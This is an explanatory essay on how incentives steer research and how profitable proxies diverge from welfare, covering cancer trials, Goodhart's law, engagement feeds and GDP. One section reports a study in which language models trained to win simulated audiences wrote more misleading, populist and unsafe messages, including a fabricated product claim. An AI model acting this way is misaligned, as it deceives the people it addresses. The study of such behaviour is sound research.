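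Even a society with no bias against long projects would prefer quick results, other things being equal, so Budish and colleagues compared private trials with public ones. A survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with about 9% fewer public trials and 13% fewer private ones. Public money paid for essentially all of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor. All six drugs that regulators had approved to prevent cancer had relied on either a surrogate endpoint or publicly funded trials.

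The researchers then estimated how many more Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 would have survived if survival rates for other cancers had improved as they had for blood cancers. Five-year survival would have been 13 percentage points higher on average, or about one more year of life per patient and 890,000 life-years in total. At $100,000 per life-year, that is worth $89 billion, with a 95% confidence interval from $7 billion to $172 billion. Quicker trials would have saved lives even without a bias against long projects, so this figure does not measure the harm done by that bias. The evidence that the bias exists is much stronger than the evidence about its size.

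*Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs*, a study of cancer trials in poor countries, claims to contradict Budish and colleagues' finding that companies run more trials for cancers with shorter survival. It reports that companies mainly sponsor trials for common cancers such as breast and prostate, which many patients survive for years. But these cancers also have far more patients. The objection is weak because Budish and colleagues found the same pattern after adjusting for the number of patients and when they compared stages of the same cancer.

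Their data can't separate the effect of patents from that of managers' impatience. Williams told Drug Discovery News that the result "doesn't mean that the private firms are doing anything wrong", given the incentives they face. The result is still a plain case of system-level misalignment, since few cancer patients would choose a research programme according to when a patent expires.

### Research for people without money

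The planner in Acemoglu's model serves a single representative household, so the model can't represent differences between rich and poor. In practice, medical research responds to the amount of disease in rich countries but not in poor ones, according to a study he wrote with Jacob Moscona and others. Most people with malaria are in the position of Cal, who wanted medicine but had no money to spend on it.

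GlaxoSmithKline had a malaria vaccine candidate that sat unused for 15 years. According to *Making Practical Markets for Vaccines*, the company apparently began trials only after outside funders offered to help pay for them. Since it already had the candidate, the delay was not due to a lack of ideas. In 2021 the vaccine became the first that the World Health Organization recommended for widespread use against malaria in children.

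Farmers in poor countries have a similar problem. Plant breeders mostly develop seeds that resist the pests of North America and Europe, which differ from those elsewhere. Moscona and Karthik Sastry estimate that world agricultural output could be 58% higher if breeders focused more on conditions in poorer countries. That estimate is very large, but even a small fraction of it would show that the direction of plant breeding matters.

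Governments can encourage companies to develop a product by enlarging its market as well as by paying for research. In 1991 American health officials recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began to cover the full cost of flu vaccines. The economist Amy Finkelstein studied these changes and a 1986 law that protected makers of childhood vaccines from lawsuits, and found that clinical trials of the affected vaccines became about two and a half times as likely.

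The effect had limits. She found no increase in patents, which suggests that companies were mainly testing vaccines they already knew how to make. She also estimated that an extra dollar of expected annual revenue from a vaccine brings only about 6 cents a year in additional research spending. But in the COVID-19 pandemic, enormous demand and public funding produced entirely new vaccines within a year.

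### Technology on a course of its own

In all these cases, researchers respond to prices, laws and budgets. Another tradition holds that people have much less say than this suggests, because technology develops by a logic of its own.

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave the classic account in *The Technological Society* (first published in French in 1954). He used "technique" to mean every method that people have rationally designed for efficiency, including machines, management and propaganda. He argued that once someone has calculated that one method is more efficient, nobody really chooses it, any more than we choose whether four is greater than three. Each improvement also creates problems that need further techniques, so technique as a whole grows without anyone deciding that it should.

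Ellul's argument is strongest when everyone agrees on how to measure efficiency. The most efficient way to treat cancer depends on whether we count profit per year of patent or years of healthy life per pound. In a sample of 71 medical technologies, Acemoglu found that a dollar spent on prevention gained about 60% more healthy life than a dollar spent on cures. If healthy life per dollar set research priorities, they would favour prevention.

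The political theorist Langdon Winner took Ellul seriously but doubted that technology has a will. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), he argued that people drift into technological change without examining it and then adapt their ends to their means. His later essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) describes a mechanical tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed. The machine was rough with the fruit, so plant breeders produced tougher tomatoes, which had less taste. It was also too expensive for small farms, and the number of Californian tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Winner saw no plot behind this. He thought that people have the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, and lose much of it once money, equipment and habits have grown up around the design. Economists have a similar idea, which they call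 path dependence.

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, makes a more cheerful case in *What Technology Wants* (2010). He calls the whole interconnected system of technology the "technium" and thinks it has tendencies of its own, such as growing more complex and diverse. He thinks historical accident and human choice mostly affect the details and the timing.

His best evidence is simultaneous invention. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on 14 February 1876. If Bell had never lived, we would still have had telephones at about the same time.

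Such cases show that individual inventors are replaceable, but not that the invention would have come regardless of what people wanted. Bell and Gray were both trying to send several telegraph messages down one wire because telegraph companies would pay handsomely for that. They had the same science and the same customers, so it isn't surprising that they came up with the same invention. The scientists in Acemoglu's model are replaceable too, yet a change in markups changes what they all work on.

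Writers on autonomous technology also point to lock-in, in which an early lead makes a technology hard to dislodge. But this conflicts with the evidence from simultaneous invention, because if a small early advantage can decide which of two technologies wins, the outcome was not inevitable. Cars show both the strength of lock-in and its limits. Around 1900 perhaps a third of cars on American roads were electric, but petrol cars then took over almost completely for most of a century. By 2024, after subsidies, emissions rules and decades of work on batteries for phones and laptops, more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide were electric or plug-in hybrids.

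### Haff's technosphere

The geologist Peter Haff places technology alongside the atmosphere and the biosphere as a sphere of the Earth. His "technosphere" includes most of the world's people as well as their machines, farms, companies and governments. Haff (2014), in *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene*, sums up its behaviour in six rules:

- **inaccessibility**: large parts of the technosphere cannot directly influence the people in them
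- **impotence**: most people cannot significantly influence large technological systems
- **control**: nobody can control a technological system that has more kinds of behaviour than they have
- **reciprocity**: a person can interact directly only with systems of their own size
- **performance**: most people must do some work that keeps the technosphere running
- **provision**: the technosphere must give most people conditions in which they can survive and function.

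A commuter can make choices about her car, her employer and where she buys petrol, but she cannot change the transport system as a whole. Selling her car would not noticeably reduce traffic, and she would still have to get to work. She also depends for her food on the same system that makes driving necessary.

Haff (2023), in *Technosphere*, goes further and argues that the technosphere has agency and an "intrinsic purpose", its own survival. He doesn't mean that it is conscious or has intentions. He makes this claim because nobody designed it, it grew through feedback on a scale few people understood, and it keeps running although nobody fully knows how it works. He also thinks it tends to use more and more energy, because when energy is abundant, use can rise in more ways than it can stay level.

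The rules about individuals are largely right, but they don't establish that the technosphere is beyond collective control. Haff argues that it is, based on the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who showed that a regulator needs enough different responses to counter the disturbances it faces. But to hold one outcome steady, a regulator needs to counter only the disturbances that affect that outcome. For example, governments removed lead from petrol for road vehicles country by country, finishing with Algeria in 2021, though they couldn't predict or direct most of what oil companies and drivers did.

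The purpose he describes is also too general to explain why technology takes any particular direction. He attributes it to every system, which would include a thunderstorm. A technosphere could survive on coal or on sunlight, with more cancer cures or more prevention, so the need to survive doesn't explain which of these it ends up with. He also proposes that people accept rising energy use in return for directing the energy towards things like medicine and removing carbon from the air, which would be impossible if nobody could steer where the energy goes.

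Discard Studies' *Anthropocene Adjustments* (2016) objects that Haff's description of labour as a kind of natural metabolism hides the politics involved, including who has to live with the waste. Haff answers critics of his physical approach by arguing that physical necessity limits what humane principles can achieve. He is right that such limits exist, but they do not include patent terms or insurance rules.

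### Refusals

In *Integrating Ethical Values and Economic Value to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Korinek (2019) rejects "techno-fatalism". He argues that people, for now, still choose which innovations to pursue, and that societies can steer those choices through law and shared values. He also points out that the first welfare theorem gives no reason to leave the direction of technology to markets, because it concerns the use of existing resources and doesn't apply to new technology.

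Several societies have refused a technology that was ready to use. Austria finished building a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, but 50.5% of voters rejected it in a 1978 referendum, and it has never run. France had access to much the same science and went on to generate around 70% of its electricity from nuclear power. The main causes of this difference were political, and neither the technology itself nor market size can explain it.

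Kelly responds to such examples by arguing that bans only postpone a technology. He looked at past prohibitions and found that most did not last, and that other places usually carried on with the technology. Austria's vote didn't stop nuclear power elsewhere. But some technologies have stalled everywhere. Concorde carried passengers faster than sound from 1976 to 2003, and no airline has offered supersonic flights since. It burned a lot of fuel, and many countries banned it from flying at supersonic speed over land because of the noise. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys by 2018, yet nobody has produced a verified human clone. Many countries forbid human cloning, and few people want it. A society can keep refusing a technology much more easily when demand is low, so these cases don't show that it could as easily give up a profitable one.

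Korinek explains that profitable technologies are harder to refuse because people differ in their scruples, and whoever has the fewest is the most likely to take up a lucrative opportunity that others find objectionable. This can cause a race to the bottom, even if most people in the industry would rather not take part. It also explains much of what Ellul and Haff observed, because one person's refusal makes little difference when somebody else is ready to step in.

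The economic account, with politics added, explains the cases better than the idea that technology has a course of its own, because it also predicts when the direction will change. Spinning patents rose when the cotton supply changed, green patents fell with the price of gas, and vaccine trials multiplied when a public insurer began to pay. Theories of autonomous technology explain why nobody in particular decided on these changes, but they would have fitted equally well if the changes had gone the other way.

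The target of research therefore changes with the rules and with who has money to spend. If a chemist gives up work on drugs for late-stage cancer out of principle, a colleague will probably take over the project. If Budish and colleagues are right about patents, a legislature could change what thousands of chemists work on by starting the patent term when a drug goes on sale. The United States took a step in that direction in 2010, when it gave some biologic drugs 12 years of exclusive sales from the date of approval, however long their trials had taken.

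## How profitable proxies part from what people value

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something people value but find hard to measure. A blood count in a leukaemia trial is one example. Television channels use viewing figures as a proxy for enjoyment, and investors treat profit as a sign that a firm makes things people want.

Proxies often become less reliable once people have a reason to raise them. The British economist Charles Goodhart noticed this in monetary policy in 1975, when he wrote that statistical regularities tend to collapse once officials use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, Heylighen (2026) notes in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that counting scientists' publications encourages them to publish more papers of lower average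 quality. Strathern's wording is a little too strong, because a proxy can get worse and still be useful. Pupils who cram for a good maths test still learn some maths.

### Omission, extremes and gaming

Some proxies fail because they leave something out. If a call centre rewards staff for the number of calls they finish in an hour, even honest staff will hurry callers off the phone, whether or not they have solved the problem.

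Other proxies fail only at extreme values. Suppose a restaurant's rating is its true quality plus luck, and the two vary equally and independently. A restaurant that scores one point above average is then typically half a point better than average, and one that scores four points above is typically two points better. The harder we select for high scores, the more those scores overstate quality. The relationship between a proxy and what people value can also change outside its usual range. People who watch a video service for an hour a week may enjoy it more than those who watch for ten minutes, but we can infer little from that about someone who watches for six hours a night.

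Gaming a measure requires someone who understands it and wants something else. In 1902 the French authorities in Hanoi paid a bounty for every rat's tail. Hunters cut off the tails and let the rats go to breed, and tailless rats were soon running around the city.

The right remedy depends on the cause. The call centre can start counting solved problems, and the video service can check whether its heaviest users are still enjoying themselves. Rat hunters will adapt to a new measure too, so the authorities need inspections or a measure that is hard to fake. *Building less-flawed metrics* adds another cause, which is confusion about the goal or an incoherent goal. No measure can track what society wants if society has no consistent ranking, as with the three groups of voters choosing between a hospital, a railway and a tax cut.

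### A budget shared with something unmeasured

A useful proxy can become harmful merely because it leaves out things people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine that can increase only the ones specified to it. In its example, the designer of a content feed cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, but measures only the first two. To represent limited attention and screen space, the paper caps the sum of the squares of the four amounts at 100.

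The same rule works with just two attributes, revenue and wellbeing. Suppose the designer values their sum.

| Revenue (measured) | Wellbeing (unmeasured) | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

Raising revenue from 2.8 to 6 lowers wellbeing by only 1.6 units, so total value rises. Adding the last 0.4 units of revenue reduces wellbeing by 2.8 units. Total value peaks when each attribute is about 7.1, but someone who sees only the revenue figures cannot tell, because revenue rises in every row.

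Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every unmeasured attribute will be at its minimum, because the machine can exchange any remaining wellbeing for more revenue. They also show that total value will end up below any level we name if some unmeasured attribute can fall far enough and if pushing the world too far in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable. The second condition tends to hold when extra amounts of an attribute matter less and take more resources to produce. A floor on an unmeasured attribute therefore helps a great deal. If a law kept wellbeing from falling below 6, the machine in the example would stop at a revenue of 8 and a wellbeing of 6, for a total value of 14.

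They propose two other remedies. If the machine can leave all the unmeasured attributes as they were, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. Or people can keep revising the proxy to cover whatever they currently care about most, which works if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Combining the two remedies reaches the best possible outcome.

A company can revise its internal targets in this way, but nobody can redefine profit when pursuing it starts to do harm. The nearest equivalent is to change the taxes and laws that determine what is profitable. However, the model leaves out a correction that markets have, because its unhappy users never leave and so a fall in their wellbeing never reduces revenue.

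### When rivals compete on the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's machine has no competitors. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) simulates about a hundred people who compete on a proxy for a goal they may also care about. They could be scientists who need publications but also want to discover something.

Each person has a level of effort, e, and a practice, which is a way of working learnt from others. Braganza draws the proxy and the goal as two directions separated by an angle γ. A practice points in a direction at an angle θ from the proxy, and a person's results are

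proxy = e × cos θ

goal = e × cos(γ − θ).

Suppose γ, the angle between the goal and the proxy, is 45° and effort is 10. Aiming straight at the goal produces 10 units of the goal and 7.1 units of the proxy, and aiming straight at the proxy reverses those amounts. If γ is more than 90°, aiming straight at the proxy damages the goal.

The intensity of competition is the share of people who count as losers, so at 0.9 only the top tenth win. In every round, people decide how hard to work by weighing the effort against any satisfaction they get from serving the goal and against how they stand relative to the cut-off. Falling short of the cut-off hurts more than beating it by the same amount pleases. Losers also risk being forced out. A newcomer who has learnt a winner's practice, with small variations, replaces each person who is forced out.

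Braganza first ran the model for 100 rounds with people who didn't care about the goal. Moderate competition made them work harder and kept talented people in the system, which improved performance on both the proxy and the goal. But people with goal-oriented practices were more likely to become discouraged or be forced out, so the proxy and the goal diverged. Performance on the goal peaked when competition was about 0.6. Beyond that, so many people gave up that average effort fell.

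When people cared moderately about the goal, practices drifted towards the proxy over 10,000 rounds but stopped short of serving it alone. People with the most proxy-oriented practices got so little satisfaction from their work that they didn't make enough effort to survive. Fiercer competition sped up the drift but hardly changed where it ended, and achievement of the goal now peaked when competition was only about 0.2. When people could choose their practices as well as inherit them, caring about the goal held back the drift roughly twice as well.

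Braganza calls the result "lock-in". The system stays misaligned with the goal even though everyone in it values the goal and knows how little they contribute to it.

The figures 0.6 and 0.2 don't correspond to anything we could measure in a real industry. The conclusion that moderate competition is best depends on how discouragement works in the model, and it disappeared when Braganza used a simpler account of how people value winning and a different selection rule. The limit on the drift survived both changes, so it is the more robust result. Syverson's evidence on productivity suggests that real selection among firms is slow and noisy, which would slow the drift.

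Economists who study pay have similarly concluded that the worse a performance measure is, the weaker the incentives based on it should be, and that a fixed wage is best if the measure is useless. Fixed wages are common, so many employers seem to protect their staff from bad proxies. Economists often assume that competition between firms will eliminate bad pay schemes, but Braganza points out that no similar process eliminates whole societies that rely too heavily on profit.

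### Failure from whose point of view?

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2024), by John, Caldwell and colleagues including Braganza, extends the idea to brains and ecosystems. They argue that whenever a regulator uses an imperfect proxy to reward or select agents, the proxy comes under pressure to become a worse guide to the goal. The regulator may then change the measure, and the agents may adapt again. They call this cycle a "proxy treadmill".

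Pernu (2024), in *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, replies that this account is not fully general and whether a proxy fails depends on the point of view. The dopamine system of someone with an addiction may be working normally, and fail only in relation to the person's long-term plans. Similarly, the time people spend scrolling a feed may be an excellent proxy for advertising revenue, in which case the company's shareholders have no reason to call it a failure. A critic has to say whose goal the feed should have served, and why.

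One commentator objected to the Hanoi bounty example, seeing it as part of an exploitative colonial project rather than as a faulty measure. Another observed that everyday rules of thumb also rely on proxies but don't fail in this way, perhaps because the two sides want the same thing. Shoppers can safely judge melons by their smell until growers find out and start spraying them with scent.

### What a feed shows people and what they say they want

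In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) tested an engagement-based feed by asking users about the posts it selected. In February 2023 they recruited about 800 users of Twitter (now X), which ranked posts largely by how likely people were to respond to them. They compared about ten posts the algorithm had chosen for each user with about ten recent posts from accounts the user followed, asking whether the user wanted to see posts like these.

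Of the political posts chosen by the algorithm, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% of those shown in chronological order. Users said the algorithm's political posts made them feel worse about their opponents, and they wanted to see these posts less than the chronological ones. Across all topics, however, they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices. Engagement was therefore a tolerable proxy for what users wanted in general but a bad one for politics, where people often reply to things they dislike.

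The researchers also ranked the same posts by what users said they wanted. This reduced anger and hostility, but it may have reinforced echo chambers. What people say they want is only another proxy for what they would endorse on reflection. The study covers one platform in one month, so it can't show how people would feel after a year with a different feed.

### Language models that compete for an audience

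El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training language models to win customers, votes and attention makes them less honest. Two small open models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. A third model simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who compared two messages at a time and chose one.

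El and Zou trained the models to write more like the winners. Another model then checked the messages for falsehoods and other problems. The table shows the results for a version of the training in which the models also learnt to predict what the audience would say about each message.

| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained self | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
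| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also increased. The paper's headline figures need careful reading. The "188.6% more disinformation" on social media refers to Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. The abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the first figure is for Llama and the second is for Qwen.

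Dishonesty also explains little of the models' success. After training, Llama misrepresented about three more products in every thousand, but it won about six more comparisons in every hundred. Most of its advantage must have come from something else, such as a livelier style. The extra falsehoods look more like a by-product of training than what training selected for, although they can still do harm.

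The results also depended on the simulated audience. When El and Zou described its members by age, sex, education and income instead of by biography, misrepresentation in sales and populism in elections still rose by nearly a fifth on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

Simulated audiences can predict first impressions fairly well. Human raters preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, almost exactly the simulated figure. But simulated customers never receive the product. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. A real buyer who received hard plastic could return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish fabrication in ways their simulated audience couldn't. They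 also point out that the simulation would become more realistic if people let AI assistants do their shopping.

### Why profit can be a good proxy

Defenders of markets can argue that profit is harder to fake than clicks because it depends on what happens after the sale. Suppose a café makes £2 profit on an honest lunch and can make an extra £6 by serving stale food. It profits from cheating a tourist who won't return, but if it cheats a weekly customer who then stops coming, it gains £6 once and loses £104 a year.

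Reputation extends this protection to people who buy only once. In *The Value of Reputation on eBay*, Paul Resnick and colleagues (2006) arranged for an established seller to sell matched lots of vintage postcards under his own name and under new names. Buyers paid about 8% more when they could see his record. In *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene*, Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2009) found that Los Angeles restaurants had better hygiene if they belonged to a chain or were in areas with more repeat customers. Hygiene improved further when restaurants had to display their inspection grades, so reputation alone had not been enough.

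New firms provide another check. If every café in town serves stale food, someone can make money by opening a better one. In terms of the feed example, these checks tie the unmeasured quality to the measured one, because a firm that lets the unmeasured one fall loses revenue. Profit is then a much better proxy than you would expect from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

### Where customers can't punish a bad firm

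The checks work best for things like bread, which people buy often and can judge for themselves. They work less well for funerals, which people rarely arrange, for car repairs, which many customers can't judge even afterwards, and for cigarettes, which take decades to cause cancer. Reviews help only if they are genuine, and *Fake It Till You Make It* (Luca and Zervas, 2016) reports that Yelp's filter flagged roughly 16% of restaurant reviews in Boston as suspicious.

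Competition doesn't always reward honesty. Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson (2006) explain why in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, using examples such as hotels. Suppose a room costs £100 to provide. Every hotel charges £80, and half the guests also pay £40 in fees they hadn't noticed, so the hotels break even. A new hotel charges £100 with no hidden fees and warns people about its rivals' fees. Guests who heed the warning can now avoid those fees and stay at the old hotels for £80, so they have no reason to pay the new hotel £100.

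Advertising-funded platforms escape several of these checks. Their users don't pay, so disappointed users can withhold only their attention. Leaving on your own is hard if all your friends are on the platform, and some users would even pay for the platform to disappear for everyone. Repeat use is also a poor sign of satisfaction when a product is hard to stop using. The woman who watches videos every night instead of visiting her father counts as a loyal customer, and a rival that made it easier for her to stop would lose her viewing time.

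Profit also doesn't measure the value of things that people can't politely buy. A lonely man might value an evening with an old friend more than anything in the shops, but offering her £50 to come would probably spoil it. Her employer can offer her £50 to work an extra shift that evening, and if she accepts, the work counts towards GDP, which the visit would not have done. Because her employer can offer money for her evening and her friend can't, the wage doesn't measure what the evening is worth. She is still free to turn down the shift, and firms can make friendship easier by selling train tickets, phone calls and tables in cafés.

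## How far economic success and individual welfare diverge in the data

A feed that angers its readers and a hotel that hides its fees show that profit can diverge from what people value, but they don't show how much of the economy works this way. To find out, economists compare a measure of economic success, such as GDP, sales or productivity, with a separate measure of how people fare. Their results range from an almost perfect match between the two to outright conflict.

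### Rich countries and good lives

GDP per head leaves out free time, life expectancy and income inequality. Jones and Klenow (2016), in *Beyond GDP?*, built a measure that includes all three. To compare France with the United States, they consider a person who could live in either country but doesn't know who they would be there. They calculate how far American consumption would have to fall for that person to be indifferent between the two.

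The measure treats every doubling of a person's consumption as equally valuable. A country where half the people spend £10,000 a year and half spend £40,000 therefore ranks level with one where everybody spends £20,000, although average spending in the first country is £25,000. The measure also gives a lot of weight to extra years of life. On roughly Jones and Klenow's assumptions, a country where people live to 84 but consume 20% less ranks about level with one where they live to 80.

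Across the 13 countries with the most detailed data, this measure and GDP per head have a correlation of 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect match. The gap between the two can still be large for a particular country, and the median gap is about 35%. French income per head was 67% of the American figure, but French welfare was 92%, because the French live longer, work less and have less inequality. South Africa had 16% of American income per head and about 7% of American welfare. Differences in mortality explain more of these gaps than any other factor.

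Some of the correlation is built in, because richer countries consume more and consumption is a large part of the welfare measure. Rich countries also tend to have better hospitals and courts, so the correlation doesn't show that more output alone would make people in a poor country as well off as people in a rich one. The measure assumes that people everywhere have the same tastes. It also values all spending equally, whether the money is lost on a slot machine or spent on a wedding.

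### Who keeps the gains from innovation

The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovative firms in the United States have kept very little of the benefit from their innovations, though a country could grow richer while such firms kept most of it. According to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, he found that innovators outside farming captured about 2.2% of the total gains over the post-war period. Their share started at about 7% and shrank as their advantage wore off.

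Suppose an invention saves people £100 a year. The inventor keeps £7 in the first year, and competition reduces that income by a fifth every year afterwards. After 16 years the inventor has collected £34 out of £1,600, or about 2%. Buyers have received nearly all the rest through lower prices.

During the boom in technology shares between 1995 and 2000, "new economy" firms gained about $6 trillion in value. Nordhaus described a case that would justify this increase, in which the firms produced 5% of national output, their productivity growth jumped from 5% to 15% a year, and they kept 90% of the resulting gains. If innovators usually keep only 2.2%, as he estimated, investors were expecting far too much.

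The estimate is an average for a whole economy over half a century, so some firms may have kept much more. It also measures the value of innovations by how much they reduce costs, so it leaves out any harm to outsiders.

Buyers benefit when innovators keep only a small share of the value their inventions create. But that share varies between inventions, so firms can still neglect research that would have helped people more, as they do with long cancer trials.

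### Income and life satisfaction

Surveys can measure welfare without relying on the value of what people buy. In many of them, people place their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst life they can imagine, to 10, the best. Stevenson and Wolfers (2008), in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*, combined many such surveys and found that people in richer countries are more satisfied on average, with no level of income beyond which the link disappears.

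The link between income and life satisfaction is roughly logarithmic, like the one Jones and Klenow assume. Within a country, doubling a person's income goes with a rise of about 0.3 points on the ladder, other things equal. At that rate, an extra £10,000 a year raises someone who earns £10,000 by 0.3 points and someone who earns £100,000 by only 0.04. Both payments add the same amount to GDP, so if most new income goes to people who already earn a lot, GDP can grow strongly while satisfaction hardly rises.

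Whether growth makes a country happier over time is much more controversial. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but that Americans as a whole had not become happier as their incomes rose. One explanation is that people judge their income by comparing it with other people's, and that comparison doesn't change if everyone's income doubles.

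Stevenson and Wolfers found that happiness rose with economic growth within countries, and concluded that absolute income matters more than comparisons. Easterlin replied in *Paradox Lost?* that such critics fail to separate long-term growth from booms and recessions. Happiness falls in a recession and recovers afterwards, so a short series of surveys can show a link between growth and happiness that disappears over several decades. O'Connor's review, *The Easterlin Paradox* (2026), finds no meaningful correlation between long-run growth in GDP and long-run growth in happiness.

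A possible reason for the difference is that recessions lower life satisfaction more than booms raise it. Jan-Emmanuel De Neve and colleagues found in 2018 that life satisfaction was more than twice as sensitive to falls in output as to rises. Two years of 2% growth and one year of 2% decline would then leave people about 2% richer but no more satisfied.

Easterlin's result is also sensitive to small changes. The charity adviser Founders Pledge repeated his analysis in *Does Economic Growth Meaningfully Improve Well-being?* and found that the paradox largely disappeared when it either counted one more country among those moving from communism to capitalism or used data from 2020 instead of 2019.

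This fragility is to be expected, because the effect in dispute is small. Income per head that grows by 2% a year takes 35 years to double. If the 0.3 points per doubling applied to whole countries over time, satisfaction would rise by less than a hundredth of a point a year. A change in divorce rates, unemployment or the wording of a survey could easily hide so small a rise.

Even if Easterlin is right, growth has no relationship with satisfaction over time, rather than a negative one. Average satisfaction also misses some of the benefits growth can bring. If everyone lives ten years longer at 7 out of 10, the average is still 7. People may also rate their lives more strictly as life improves, so that a 7 today describes a better life than a 7 did in 1974.

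### When pollution costs more than an industry adds

An industry's value added is its revenue minus what it pays other firms for materials and services. GDP is the sum of value added across all industries. In *Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy*, Muller, Mendelsohn and Nordhaus (2011) compared each industry's value added with the harm done by its air pollution. They used a model to estimate the damage from one more tonne of each pollutant, then multiplied that figure by the number of tonnes released. The damage per tonne depends on where the pollutant is released, because soot does more harm upwind of a city than in a desert.

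The damage exceeded value added in six industries: solid waste combustion, sewage treatment, stone quarrying, marinas, and oil-fired and coal-fired power. Coal-fired power did the most damage, about $53 billion a year. That was a little over twice its value added, though the ratio ranged from 0.8 to 5.6 under different assumptions. Most of the harm came from early deaths, so the result depends heavily on the value given to a small reduction in the risk of dying. That value comes from the amounts people accept to take such risks, for example in dangerous jobs, or pay to reduce them. Economic success and welfare therefore diverge even if we judge welfare by people's own choices.

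These industries may still have left the country better off. Value added measures what a power station earns, not the full benefit to its customers. A hospital, for example, would pay far more than its electricity bill to avoid a blackout. Towns also depend on sewage treatment. But the figures show that power companies had reason to burn coal in ways they would have avoided if they had had to pay for the damage.

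The damage can also fall while the economy grows. Muller later used the method to track changes across 2002, 2005 and 2008. Suppose output rises from 100 to 103 while pollution damage falls from 5 to 4. GDP grows by 3%, but output minus damage grows by 4.2%, so GDP understates the improvement. In 2019, Peter Tschofen, Inês Azevedo and Muller found that damage from fine particles in the United States had fallen by more than 20% between 2008 and 2014. Farms had by then overtaken power stations as the largest source. Four sectors that produced less than a fifth of GDP caused about three-quarters of the damage from economic activity.

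### Customers who want the product to disappear

Coal smoke harms people who never agreed to it. Social media poses a harder problem for defenders of markets, because some of its regular users would rather it didn't exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues measured how much American students wanted to use TikTok and Instagram, and separately how much they wanted the platforms to exist, in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025).

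In 2023 they recruited students from 365 universities. After a practice round about a ride-sharing app, users answered three sets of questions.

1. How much would someone have to pay you to deactivate your account for four weeks while everyone else carries on? A computer would draw an offer, and anyone who had said they would accept less would receive the full offer. Asking for more than you really wanted could only lose you a deal that you would have liked.
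2. How much would you want if all the other participating students at your university had also been asked to deactivate for money?
3. Would you rather that all the participating students, including you, deactivated their accounts, or that everyone kept them? The researchers said they would pick one student at random to decide for the rest, who would receive the payments they had asked for. They then added money to the option the student had turned down, to see how strong the preference was.

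| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment wanted to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment wanted when the others are also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would give up for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would give up money for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

The first row is the usual way to measure what a product is worth to its customers, and it makes both platforms look valuable. But it compares using TikTok with being the only person who doesn't. Let u(1, X) be a student's wellbeing on the platform when a share X of other students use it, and u(0, X) their wellbeing off it. If we set wellbeing in a world without the platform, u(0, 0), at zero, then

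value of access = u(1, X) − u(0, X)

value of the platform's existence = u(1, X).

For the average TikTok user, the first value is $55 and the second is −$24, so u(0, X) must be −$79. The average user is worse off on TikTok than in a world without it, but would be much worse off not using it while others do. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Such a trap requires a product that makes life worse for people who don't use it, and the non-users' answers support that. 83% of them would have given up money to have the others deactivate TikTok, and the average amount was $65.

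The second row of the table shows that the average user still wanted $39 to stay off TikTok when the others had also been asked to leave, so students do not stay only because their friends are there. An agreement to quit together is therefore not a simple way out of the trap. Each student would be tempted to return, as in the prisoner's dilemma, where each person gains by breaking an agreement that benefits them all.

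### How much the experiment shows

The researchers had promised to carry out the mass deactivation if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, but they never recruited that many, so it did not take place. Students in the Instagram study put the chance of reaching the target at 45% on average. Those who thought it more likely were no keener on the platform, so disbelief probably doesn't explain the result.

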